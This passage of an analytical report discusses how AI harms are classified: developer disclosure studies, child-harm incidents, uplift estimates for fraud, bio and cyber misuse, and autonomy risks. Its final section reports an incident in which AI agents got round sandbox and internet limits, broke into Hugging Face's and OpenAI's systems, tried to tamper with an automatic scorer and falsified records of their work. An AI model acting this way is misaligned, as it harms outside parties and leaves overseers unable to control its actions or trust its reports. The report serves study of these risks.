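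Google DeepMind's placement also has a drawback, because a threshold for high-stakes settings directs attention to elections and crises and away from cases like a chatbot that persuades a lonely person to keep paying for a subscription. The older interpersonal category covers such cases well, so a developer needs both kinds of entry.

### How fully developers report social impacts

Two cards are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outside evaluators. It looked for seven subjects from the base-system half of Solaiman and colleagues' scheme: bias and representational harm, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people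 who label data or moderate content.

For each subject they gave a report between 0 and 3 points:

- **0:** no evaluation.
- **1:** a vague mention, such as a statement that the company checks for bias.
- **2:** a concrete result with little information about the method.
- **3:** enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

For environmental and financial costs, they adapted the criteria to count information about hardware and resources. Two people independently scored 390 of the items to check whether their scores agreed.

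Developers' own reporting scored 0.77 on average, while outside evaluations scored 2.64. The gap persisted on all seven subjects after the researchers adjusted for the type of organisation, the year and other features. They estimated that the odds of a higher score were about nine to a hundred times greater for an outside evaluation, depending on the subject.

Some of this difference comes from how the researchers collected the sources. They searched for outside work on each subject, so a paper about bias was included because it evaluated bias. It can't have received zeros for the six subjects it ignored, because an average of 2.64 would then have been impossible. A developer's report did receive a zero for each subject it left out. It is fair to conclude that outsiders explain their tests much more fully when they run them, and that developers often report no test at all. This doesn't mean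 that outsiders have examined every model on every subject, and the study found that they concentrate on popular models from the United States and China.

The figure of 0.77 may also be a little too high for the reports that accompany a release. Weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models gives about 0.56 for those reports, so the higher figure probably includes results that developers published later.

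Average scores varied considerably across the study's sample of prominent developers, from 1.30 for Google and 1.18 for Meta to 0.74 for OpenAI, 0.51 for Anthropic and 0.32 for Mistral. Meta scored 2.75 for environmental costs, while Anthropic and Mistral scored zero. Meta's score suggests that this information is not too difficult to collect. Only 15 of developers' 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned data and moderation labour. Outsiders rarely filled that gap, because they can download a model and test it for bias but can't use it to find out how much annotators earned.

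The researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech, and interviewees gave commercial reasons for this. They said toxic output embarrasses a company and is already part of corporate risk management, while unequal performance is less likely to make headlines. One interviewee said that bias was not a current priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies prefer to report nothing. Ten people can't represent an industry, and few of them came from small organisations or from outside Europe and North America. But their account is believable because they were admitting something that reflects badly on their employers.

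The study scored how fully developers disclosed their evaluations, not how good the evaluations were. A poor benchmark can get a 3 if it is fully described, while an excellent test mentioned in half a sentence gets a 1. The researchers argue for assessing disclosure first because nobody can judge a test without knowing what it was. They also left out evaluations of biosecurity and similar subjects, including joint work with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, so their averages can't show whether developers report severe risks more fully than social ones.

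The Astra card suggests that they do. For one virology test, OpenAI gives the number of questions (322), the number of experts who took it (36), the score it treats as a warning sign (31%) and Astra's result (55.78%). That would surely earn a 3. OpenAI describes its tests of difficult conversations more generally and gives no human baseline or pass mark, which could earn a 2, or a 3 from a lenient annotator. This is only one card, so a firm conclusion would require applying the same scale to many severe-risk chapters.

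The seven subjects include representational harm and, under unequal performance, quality-of-service harm, but they cover allocative harm only indirectly, because the researchers excluded effects that depend on how people use a model. That limit is sensible for a study of general-purpose models, but a developer that tested its model on job applications would have had no obvious subject under which to get credit for the test.

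### Did reporting on bias and the environment decline?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reports that developers' disclosure fell over time, especially on bias and environmental costs. The best evidence comes from comparing models from the same company. Meta described its bias tests in detail for the early models OPT, LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2, but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The paper reports similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

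The quarterly average for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023. Only 11 models came out in the third quarter, so two or three thorough reports could account for much of the rise. The averages are steadier when the quarters are grouped by year and each is weighted by its number of models.

| Year | Models | Bias | Environmental costs |
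|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

On these figures, reporting on bias declined between 2023 and 2024 and then stayed level. Without the third quarter of 2025, the last one covered, the 2025 average would be 0.42 and the decline would appear to continue. It is too early to call that quarter a recovery, but citing the study for a steady fall in bias reporting without mentioning that quarter would leave out relevant evidence.

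The decline in environmental reporting is better supported, although its timing is puzzling. The researchers date it to the period after the third quarter of 2023, when the average was 0.5, but the average did not fall sharply in the next five quarters, ranging from 0.4 to 0.79. The large falls came between 2022 and 2023 and in 2025. The researchers' statistical model accounts for differences between developers, so it may detect a change that simple averages conceal. The average had not rebounded by the third quarter of 2025, when it was 0.18.

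A changing mix of developers could explain some of both trends. The number of models in the study rose from 17 in 2022 to 74 in 2024, and newcomers that publish only short announcements lower the average even if established companies report as much as before. This can't explain Meta's decline, which is measured within one company. The study's searches ended in October 2025, before either of the September 2026 cards. Chapters 4 to 9 of the Astra card have no bias section, which is consistent with the longer decline, but Anthropic's continuing tests show that the decline isn't universal.

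### What happens to children

Reports of real incidents help check whether developers test for the right things. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI plausibly harmed someone under 18 or created a credible risk of harm. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and the rest from two other public databases. The incidents involve every kind of AI, including recommendation systems and toys, so they cover more than a language model's system card could.

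The researchers coded each incident for the harm to the child, the harm to the wider population, and the main failure behind it. They took their broad headings from earlier work, including that of Shelby and colleagues and Weidinger and colleagues, and these mostly fit the incidents. The more specific types of harm had been designed with adults in mind and did not fit cases of sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and dependency, so the team added new ones. This agrees with the results of the three-part test above, since the general name for a loss usually still applies but the description of how it comes about needs revision.

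Most of the harm concerned children's dignity, their psychological state, or how others portrayed them. It occurred more often alongside misuse, weak governance or an unsuitable setting than alongside a defect in the model. Agreement between coders was acceptable for the type of harm (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but weaker for the type of failure (0.67), and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional. The databases also depend heavily on what journalists and regulators notice, so they are more likely to include a fake nude image that circulates at a school than a tutoring program that slowly discourages a child.

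Three of their cases show how far a system card can help.

In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which spread through messaging groups. The girls never used the app, so age checks and protections for young users could not have helped them. The useful control is refusing to generate the image, and developers do test for sexual content involving minors. But one developer's refusals don't prevent another company from building an app to make these images.

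The second case involves a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a character on the Character.AI platform. Jiao and colleagues recorded the harm as loss of life and the main failure as overreliance or misleadingly human-like design. They point out that such a relationship can end badly even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. OpenAI's testing has moved towards this kind of case, with under-18 tests that now include emotional reliance and self-harm, and simulated conversations that run over many turns. Even a long simulation covers only a small part of what can happen over several months, and scoring individual messages, as described earlier, could still miss this kind of harm.

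In 2025 a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student who was carrying it. The researchers coded this as a loss of rights and freedoms because he wasn't physically injured. The error was ordinary, but it became serious because the school's procedure didn't require anyone to confirm the alert before armed officers responded. The developer of a general-purpose model would never see that procedure before release.

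## How is uplift to malicious users classified?

When developers test whether a model could help a criminal, they are usually trying to estimate uplift. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using the model, compared with the best tools they could otherwise use:

*uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best other tools*

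A chatbot that repeats a dangerous passage from a textbook gives little uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI safety researchers are mainly interested in gains in ability that create or increase a risk, while researchers who study human performance use "uplift" for any measurable gain from access to AI. In this wider sense, a model that helps a nurse write clearer notes also gives uplift.

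To estimate the damage, one also needs to know how many people try and how much each success costs the victims:

*expected added harm = attempts × uplift × severity*

### A worked example: online fraud

All the numbers in this example are invented. A gang sends 100,000 messages a month, pretending to be each recipient's bank. With its usual templates, 2 recipients in 1,000 pay, losing an average of $2,000. When the gang uses a language model to write the messages, 3 in 1,000 pay. The uplift is 0.1 percentage points, so the expected added harm is 100,000 × 0.001 × $2,000, or $200,000 a month.

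The formula works only if the number of attempts stays the same, and with fraud it probably wouldn't. Suppose the model writes so quickly that the gang can send 500,000 messages instead of 100,000. Victims' losses rise from $400,000 a month before the gang had the model to $3 million. Of that $2.6 million increase, $200,000 comes from the better success rate on the original 100,000 messages. The other $2.4 million comes from the extra messages, so a test of how convincing one message is would miss most of the damage.

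A ratio can also mislead. The model makes each message 1.5 times as likely to succeed, but the same ratio could describe a rise from one in a million to 1.5 in a million, or from 40% to 60%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish uplift ratios in system cards, with confidence intervals and separate scores for people alone, the model alone and the two combined. Readers need the score for people alone to convert the ratio into a difference.

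In the first version of the example, 300 people lose money each month, and about 200 would have lost it anyway. Nobody can tell which of them are the extra 100. All 300 have suffered theft, which is an old harm. Uplift is an increase in the risk of a familiar loss, whether that loss is stolen money, a death from a weapon, or an injury after a cyberattack on a hospital.

### What the older categories leave out

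Most of these losses fit the older categories, though theft fits only loosely. The person harmed is harder to specify, because the criminal chooses the victim, who may never have used the model. The categories fail mainly on the third part of the test, which is how the system causes the harm. They don't cover a crime that a third party commits and that a model's general help made more likely. They also don't account for what the criminal could have done with other tools.

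Two older categories come close to covering uplift. One is Shelby and colleagues' "technology-facilitated violence", which includes a man who follows a former partner and interferes with her car through its app. He commits the crime, and the category identifies both the victim and the loss. But the app is the instrument of the abuse, so its designers can look for the weakness he exploited and fix it, which is worth doing whether or not he could have followed her without the app. A language model may only explain something to a user, who then attacks somebody else with other equipment. For a general-purpose model, it is essential to compare what the user could do with and without it, because almost any useful knowledge could help some criminal.

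Weidinger and colleagues' category of "malicious uses" describes the cause better. Two of its entries make a rough comparison by warning that models could make disinformation and malware cheaper to produce. But they don't measure the saving, and the category doesn't specify what the victim loses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early overview of large general-purpose models, also discusses misuse as a harm separate from inequity.

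| Entry | Names the loss | Names the bearer | Covers another person's crime | Compares with other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-facilitated violence | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the product is the instrument | No |
| Malicious uses | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Only roughly, as lower cost |
| Uplift | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A developer who reports uplift therefore still has to say what crime the model makes likelier and who would suffer from it.

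### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply the comparison to society as a whole. They study open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The "marginal risk" of these models is the extra risk from deliberate misuse, beyond the risk that closed models or older technology such as web search already create. Unlike uplift, marginal risk also takes account of what defenders do. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it:

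1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They point out that this doesn't make the six studies wrong, but none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk to society.

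Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for fake sexual images and low for software that finds security flaws. People had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But people without expertise could use open models adapted to depict a particular person, and many of the models could run on a phone. In the security case, attackers already had automated tools, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with open models. The low rating dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so the rating is now less useful than the method used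 to reach it.

People can accept all six steps and still disagree about the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow several, and the choice can decide the result.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The internet without language models | The total contribution of models | Real attackers already have models |
| The tools of a fixed year, such as 2021 in OpenAI's "net new" criterion | The effect of technical progress since then | The comparison becomes more artificial every year |
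| Other models available today | The contribution of one new release | Gradual growth disappears from view |
| The same model with restricted access | The effect of releasing the weights | The result depends on how well the restrictions work |

When a company is deciding on one release, it makes sense to compare the new model with those already available. If a criminal can download an equally capable model for free, withholding the new one protects nobody. But every developer can make the same argument, and small increases in risk can add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker's chance of success is 1% and that each of ten releases adds 0.2 percentage points. After the tenth, the chance has tripled to 3%. To notice this increase, somebody also has to keep comparing new models with a fixed point in the past.

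Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models did not give significantly more access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet does. They add that information might not be the main obstacle. A person can have correct instructions and still fail in the laboratory, so a written test isn't enough to determine how much a model helps.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

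*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet. Half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests. The other half had no access to language models, so the trial measured the models' total contribution beyond ordinary web search.

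The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

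The measured uplift on the main outcome was −1.4 percentage points, but a difference of one person means very little. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and its result doesn't show that the models were useless.

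The team also pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. It estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate by about 2 percentage points, with a range from −2 to +9. An uplift of 9 points would be alarming if each success could kill thousands of people, so the "modest" estimate does not rule out a serious risk.

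The participants' progress was more informative than the final count. Those with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored, and they succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording success at many points in a procedure and watching how people use the system, because a single yes-or-no result discards most of what researchers could learn. Volunteers in that study became confused when the AI system invented details about the laboratory equipment.

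Hong and colleagues found similar problems. Models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and novices may not know enough to notice these errors. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Participants with and without models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

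The trial differed from a real attack. The organisers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and the materials, simplifying some of the work and letting participants do the tasks separately. However, participants couldn't study outside the sessions, which a determined attacker would do. The models date from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and it is even less informative about the models of late 2026.

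### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic divides its chemical and biological thresholds by who the attacker is and whether the weapon already exists. The definitions and conclusions below come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. This model has the same weights as the public Claude Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, and only vetted users can access it directly.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
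| Attacker | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team |
| Weapon | Already known | Novel |
| What the model provides | Significant help in making or obtaining the weapon and using it | A working substitute for one of a few world-leading specialists |
| Verdict on Mythos 5.1 | Treated as having the ability | Not reached |

Both thresholds concern weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, but they relate to different parts of the formula. Far more people have a science degree than have access to a world-leading weapons specialist, so a model that reaches CB-1 could increase the number of people able to make a serious attempt. Few teams could use the help described by CB-2, but a novel weapon might do more damage because nobody has prepared a defence against it.

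Neither definition clearly covers a model that saves a skilled team months of work on a known weapon. Anthropic might reply that such a team needs the model least, and that safeguards designed for CB-1 would block many of its requests anyway. Both points are reasonable, but the same model could raise the chance of success by more percentage points for a team that already has a fair chance than for a novice who starts near zero.

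Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, and applies the matching safeguards, because it had treated weaker models that way. On a virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason not to read that score as practical uplift, since the models they used also did well on written tests. Still, Anthropic's decision is consistent with the trial, because the trial used older models and the harm would be severe enough to make safeguards sensible before there is proof.

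For its CB-2 verdict, Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model offers nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

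The scale has a baseline at its lower end, but it measures the quality of advice, not how much that advice would raise a team's chance of success. The disagreement among the three chemists also shows how much a rating depends on the rater.

In another exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on three. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. This is fairly good evidence that a model can narrow the gap between a generalist and a specialist, but every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift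 directly. The participants' opinions are weaker evidence, because people can misjudge how much a model helps them, as the shifting opinions in the laboratory trial suggest.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 mainly because of its poor judgement. The model made overoptimistic plans, rarely proposed anything new and sometimes misreported earlier findings. Users who knew how to challenge it caught such errors, while others carried them into the next step. Uplift from the same model can therefore vary greatly between users, so the definition should include the type of attacker.

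### A threshold that moved

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier description concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", whereas the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to the policy. The second description seems more accurate, because a model could greatly improve a team's chances without replacing its best scientist.

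Anthropic had already judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross CB-2. Under the new wording both statements can be true, so a model that does not cross CB-2 may still give skilled attackers significant help. Anthropic's safeguards did reflect this concern, since it restricted access to some biology research more tightly on Mythos 5 and 5.1 than on weaker models.

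In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and it later applied the CB-1 protections to Claude Sonnet 5.5 as well. It had described the earlier Sonnet 5 as giving "limited" uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability, but noted in its summary that this was uncertain.

The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, again found that CB-2 had not been crossed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but objected that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden advance before it happened. In the passages he quotes, teams made plans with the model in 16 hours, and no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for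 plans made with Opus 5.5. This estimate is closer to uplift than a rating of advice is, because it compares work with and without the model. But the graders were guessing about work that nobody did, and the estimate measures time saved on a plan, which may not be what limits an attacker.

These tests don't measure how many people would try, but developers sometimes learn about that from their own users. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The same research may have a legitimate purpose. If the concern was justified, the misuse came from trained scientists rather than novices like those in the laboratory trial.

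### What cyber scores measure

Cyber evaluations produce more precise numbers because a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results on 1,829 already published security flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, found 81.3%. Mowshowitz gives a score of 341 out of 869, or about 39%, on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, and notes that some tasks have no solution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the underlying model before its release.

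The gap of 8.3 percentage points between the two Claude models is a difference in capability, not uplift. To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare attackers who use Mythos 5.2 with similar attackers who use the best other tools, which now include other language models. A high score also doesn't show what an attacker could do to a real organisation, because a published flaw is harmless on a computer that already has the fix, and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Nor does the score measure harm to victims, so the same result could precede a stolen password or a closed hospital.

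Uplift also depends on access. The public version, Fable 5.2, blocks high-risk requests such as writing attack code and passes them to the older Opus 4.8, so an ordinary criminal's uplift depends on the safeguards and on what Opus 4.8 will do. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop could mean that fewer harmless requests were blocked by mistake, but confirming that the criminal's uplift had not changed would require counting the harmful requests that got through.

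Defenders gain from the same ability. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1, and that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler ones. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that Mozilla repairs first, so a more capable model could reduce the harm to Firefox users even as it increases the harm to people whose software nobody maintains. Unlike a capability score, Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step, on how easily people can defend themselves, accounts for this effect.

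Anthropic's higher cyber threshold, Tier 2, has the same limit. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model reaches Tier 2 if it can conduct cyber operations "completely and autonomously", develop new attack methods and adapt to stay inside a network. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The definition doesn't mention an attacker's other tools, and a model could give a human criminal a lot of uplift long before it could run a whole operation alone. Separately, if a model begins an attack nobody requested, there may be no malicious user whose chances could be compared with and without the model.

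## How are harms from a model's own autonomy classified?

Frontier safety frameworks include some risks in which the model itself takes the harmful action, without a malicious user. Developers often classify these risks under "autonomy", a term that computing ethics uses in almost the opposite sense.

In computing ethics, autonomy is a person's control over their own life, and a system does harm by reducing it, as in Shelby and colleagues' "loss of agency or control". In frontier evaluations, autonomy means a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. In Guide 51's terms, this ability is a hazard, whereas a person's loss of autonomy is a harm.

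The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's autonomy from human autonomy. It lists "loss of control" under malfunctions and "risks to human autonomy" under systemic risks. A heading that reads only "autonomy" could refer to either. A companion chatbot that discourages a lonely man from seeing his friends reduces his autonomy, even if it couldn't finish a ten-minute task alone. An agent that repairs software overnight has considerable autonomy but may not reduce anyone else's. Both kinds of autonomy are involved when people let a model make decisions they would otherwise have made themselves.

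### Four things under one heading

Frontier developers and evaluators also use "autonomy" to mean several things. For example, METR (2025) combined its research on autonomous capabilities and the automation of AI research into one workstream, which looks for capabilities that "could lead to loss of control". The grouping is convenient for an evaluator because both involve long technical tasks, but capabilities, propensities and outcomes each require different evidence.

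| Entry | Kind | Evidence for it | Who would be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing long tasks unsupervised | Capability | The model completes longer and longer tasks | Nobody directly; it depends on the task |
| Automating AI research | Capability, often measured by its effect on a company's pace | Models improve faster, and extra computing power doesn't explain it | Nobody directly; other risks may arrive sooner |
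| Acting against instructions | Propensity | The model breaks limits when it has the chance | The operator, and outsiders whose systems or data the model reaches |
| Loss of control | Outcome | People try to correct or stop a system and fail | Potentially everyone the system affects |

Autonomy, disobedience and loss of control can each occur without the others. A model that can work alone for a week may stop whenever its operator tells it to. A weak model may ignore an instruction and then fail at what it attempts. People can lose control of even an obedient system, for example if a hospital depends on it so heavily that nobody dares switch it off.

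Loss of control is also closer to a hazardous event than to a harm. A driver whose brakes fail has lost control before anyone is hurt. But people who can no longer correct a system that governs part of their lives have arguably been harmed already.

Some definitions require both a propensity and an outcome. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's "sabotage risk" concerns autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. Anthropic judged this risk very low, but not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A model that deleted an engineer's files against instructions would show a worrying propensity, but the deletion would count towards sabotage risk only if it helped to cause a catastrophe. A low estimate of sabotage risk therefore doesn't show how often a model disobeys in smaller ways.

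### An older account of harm, extended to agents

The main attempt to bring such systems into the computing-ethics account is by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. One of the team, Shalaleh Rismani, also worked on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. Chan and colleagues prefer "agency" to "autonomy", because a factory robot can run for a long time without an operator and still do only what its designers laid down. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

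- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

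In the hiring case, a model that ranks applicants for a recruiter has little agency, whereas an agent told to "fill this vacancy" might write the advertisement, screen the replies, send the rejections and adjust its approach over several weeks. A rejected applicant loses the same interview either way, but with the agent, a recruiter may never see the applicants' names and have the chance to notice a pattern in the rejections.

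Chan and colleagues expect three groups of harm from such systems. One is systemic and delayed harms, which build up from decisions that seem minor individually. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. They also cite research on recommendation systems trained to increase engagement over long periods. These systems have an incentive to change users' preferences and beliefs, because doing so may make users easier to keep.

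Another group is "collective disempowerment", in which communities lose the capacity to decide together how to govern themselves. People could gradually lose power altogether as governments and companies delegate more functions to these systems, with each step too small to worry whoever takes it. Power could also concentrate in what the sociologists Burrell and Fourcade call the "coding elite", the developers, executives, investors and academics who control the systems. Chan and colleagues also cite the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that political authority is legitimate only if people can know why it makes its decisions. If an agent's decisions form a plan that runs for years, studying any one of them may not reveal the reasons.

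The remaining group, "harms yet to be identified", is a list of behaviours, including reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a program trained on a boat-racing game left the course and kept circling because that earned more points than finishing. The list also includes the pursuit of goals that help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring money. Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that more reinforcement learning made a language model express such goals more often, but caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

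The first two groups fit Shelby and colleagues' category of societal harm fairly well. The third fails the test of loss, bearer and cause because it specifies neither a loss nor a bearer. It is still useful because it identifies behaviour for testers to look for before anyone knows whom that behaviour will hurt.

Critics object that describing software as an agent draws attention away from the people who built it. Chan and colleagues reply that agency and responsibility are separate, just as an employer can be liable for harm done by a carelessly hired employee. The principle is sound, but a headline about what "the agents" did can still make readers forget who set them running. Critics also say the paper treats more agentic systems as inevitable. Chan and colleagues answer that someone can campaign for a ban while preparing for the campaign to fail. They also predicted that investment and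 hype would keep companies from holding back even though AI systems so often don't work, and this prediction has held up well.

A more practical weakness is that the four characteristics have no scale. Chan and colleagues call for one, and suggest that regulators could bar systems above a certain level of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and health care. Their proposal resembles a capability threshold, but it would restrict where people use a system rather than whether a developer may release it.

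### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a difficult cybersecurity test on several models with reduced safeguards. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

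Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they had a general method for producing the answers, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, reports in a separate summary (Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

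The losses were those of an ordinary security breach. The agents obtained credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face, and copied some private test data to a public page. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. People whose account credentials the agents used suffered something close to what Shelby and colleagues call a privacy violation, but the older categories do not fit the theft of a company's secrets well.

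The cause is much harder to label.

| Label | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Unauthorised access to another company's systems | No person intended or requested the attack |
| Accident | OpenAI did not want it to happen | The agents worked towards it for days, and OpenAI had missed warnings |
| Malfunction | The models departed from their task | They did so skilfully, and training had rewarded similar behaviour |
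| Reward hacking | The agents were after a passing score | The label leaves out the damage to another company |
| Loss of control | For days, nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing | OpenAI could stop them once it noticed |

"Malicious use" doesn't fit the attack because taxonomies define it by a person's intent, and OpenAI describes the attack as actions "that no human directed". In Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own review said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". This doesn't make the agents' conduct innocent. METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and OpenAI quotes others that refused on ethical grounds. Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they did try to falsify records of their own work.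 These accounts all depend on text that the models generated while working, which is good evidence of their aims but not proof.

OpenAI had more warning of the Hugging Face breach than the word "accident" suggests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced those attempts. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

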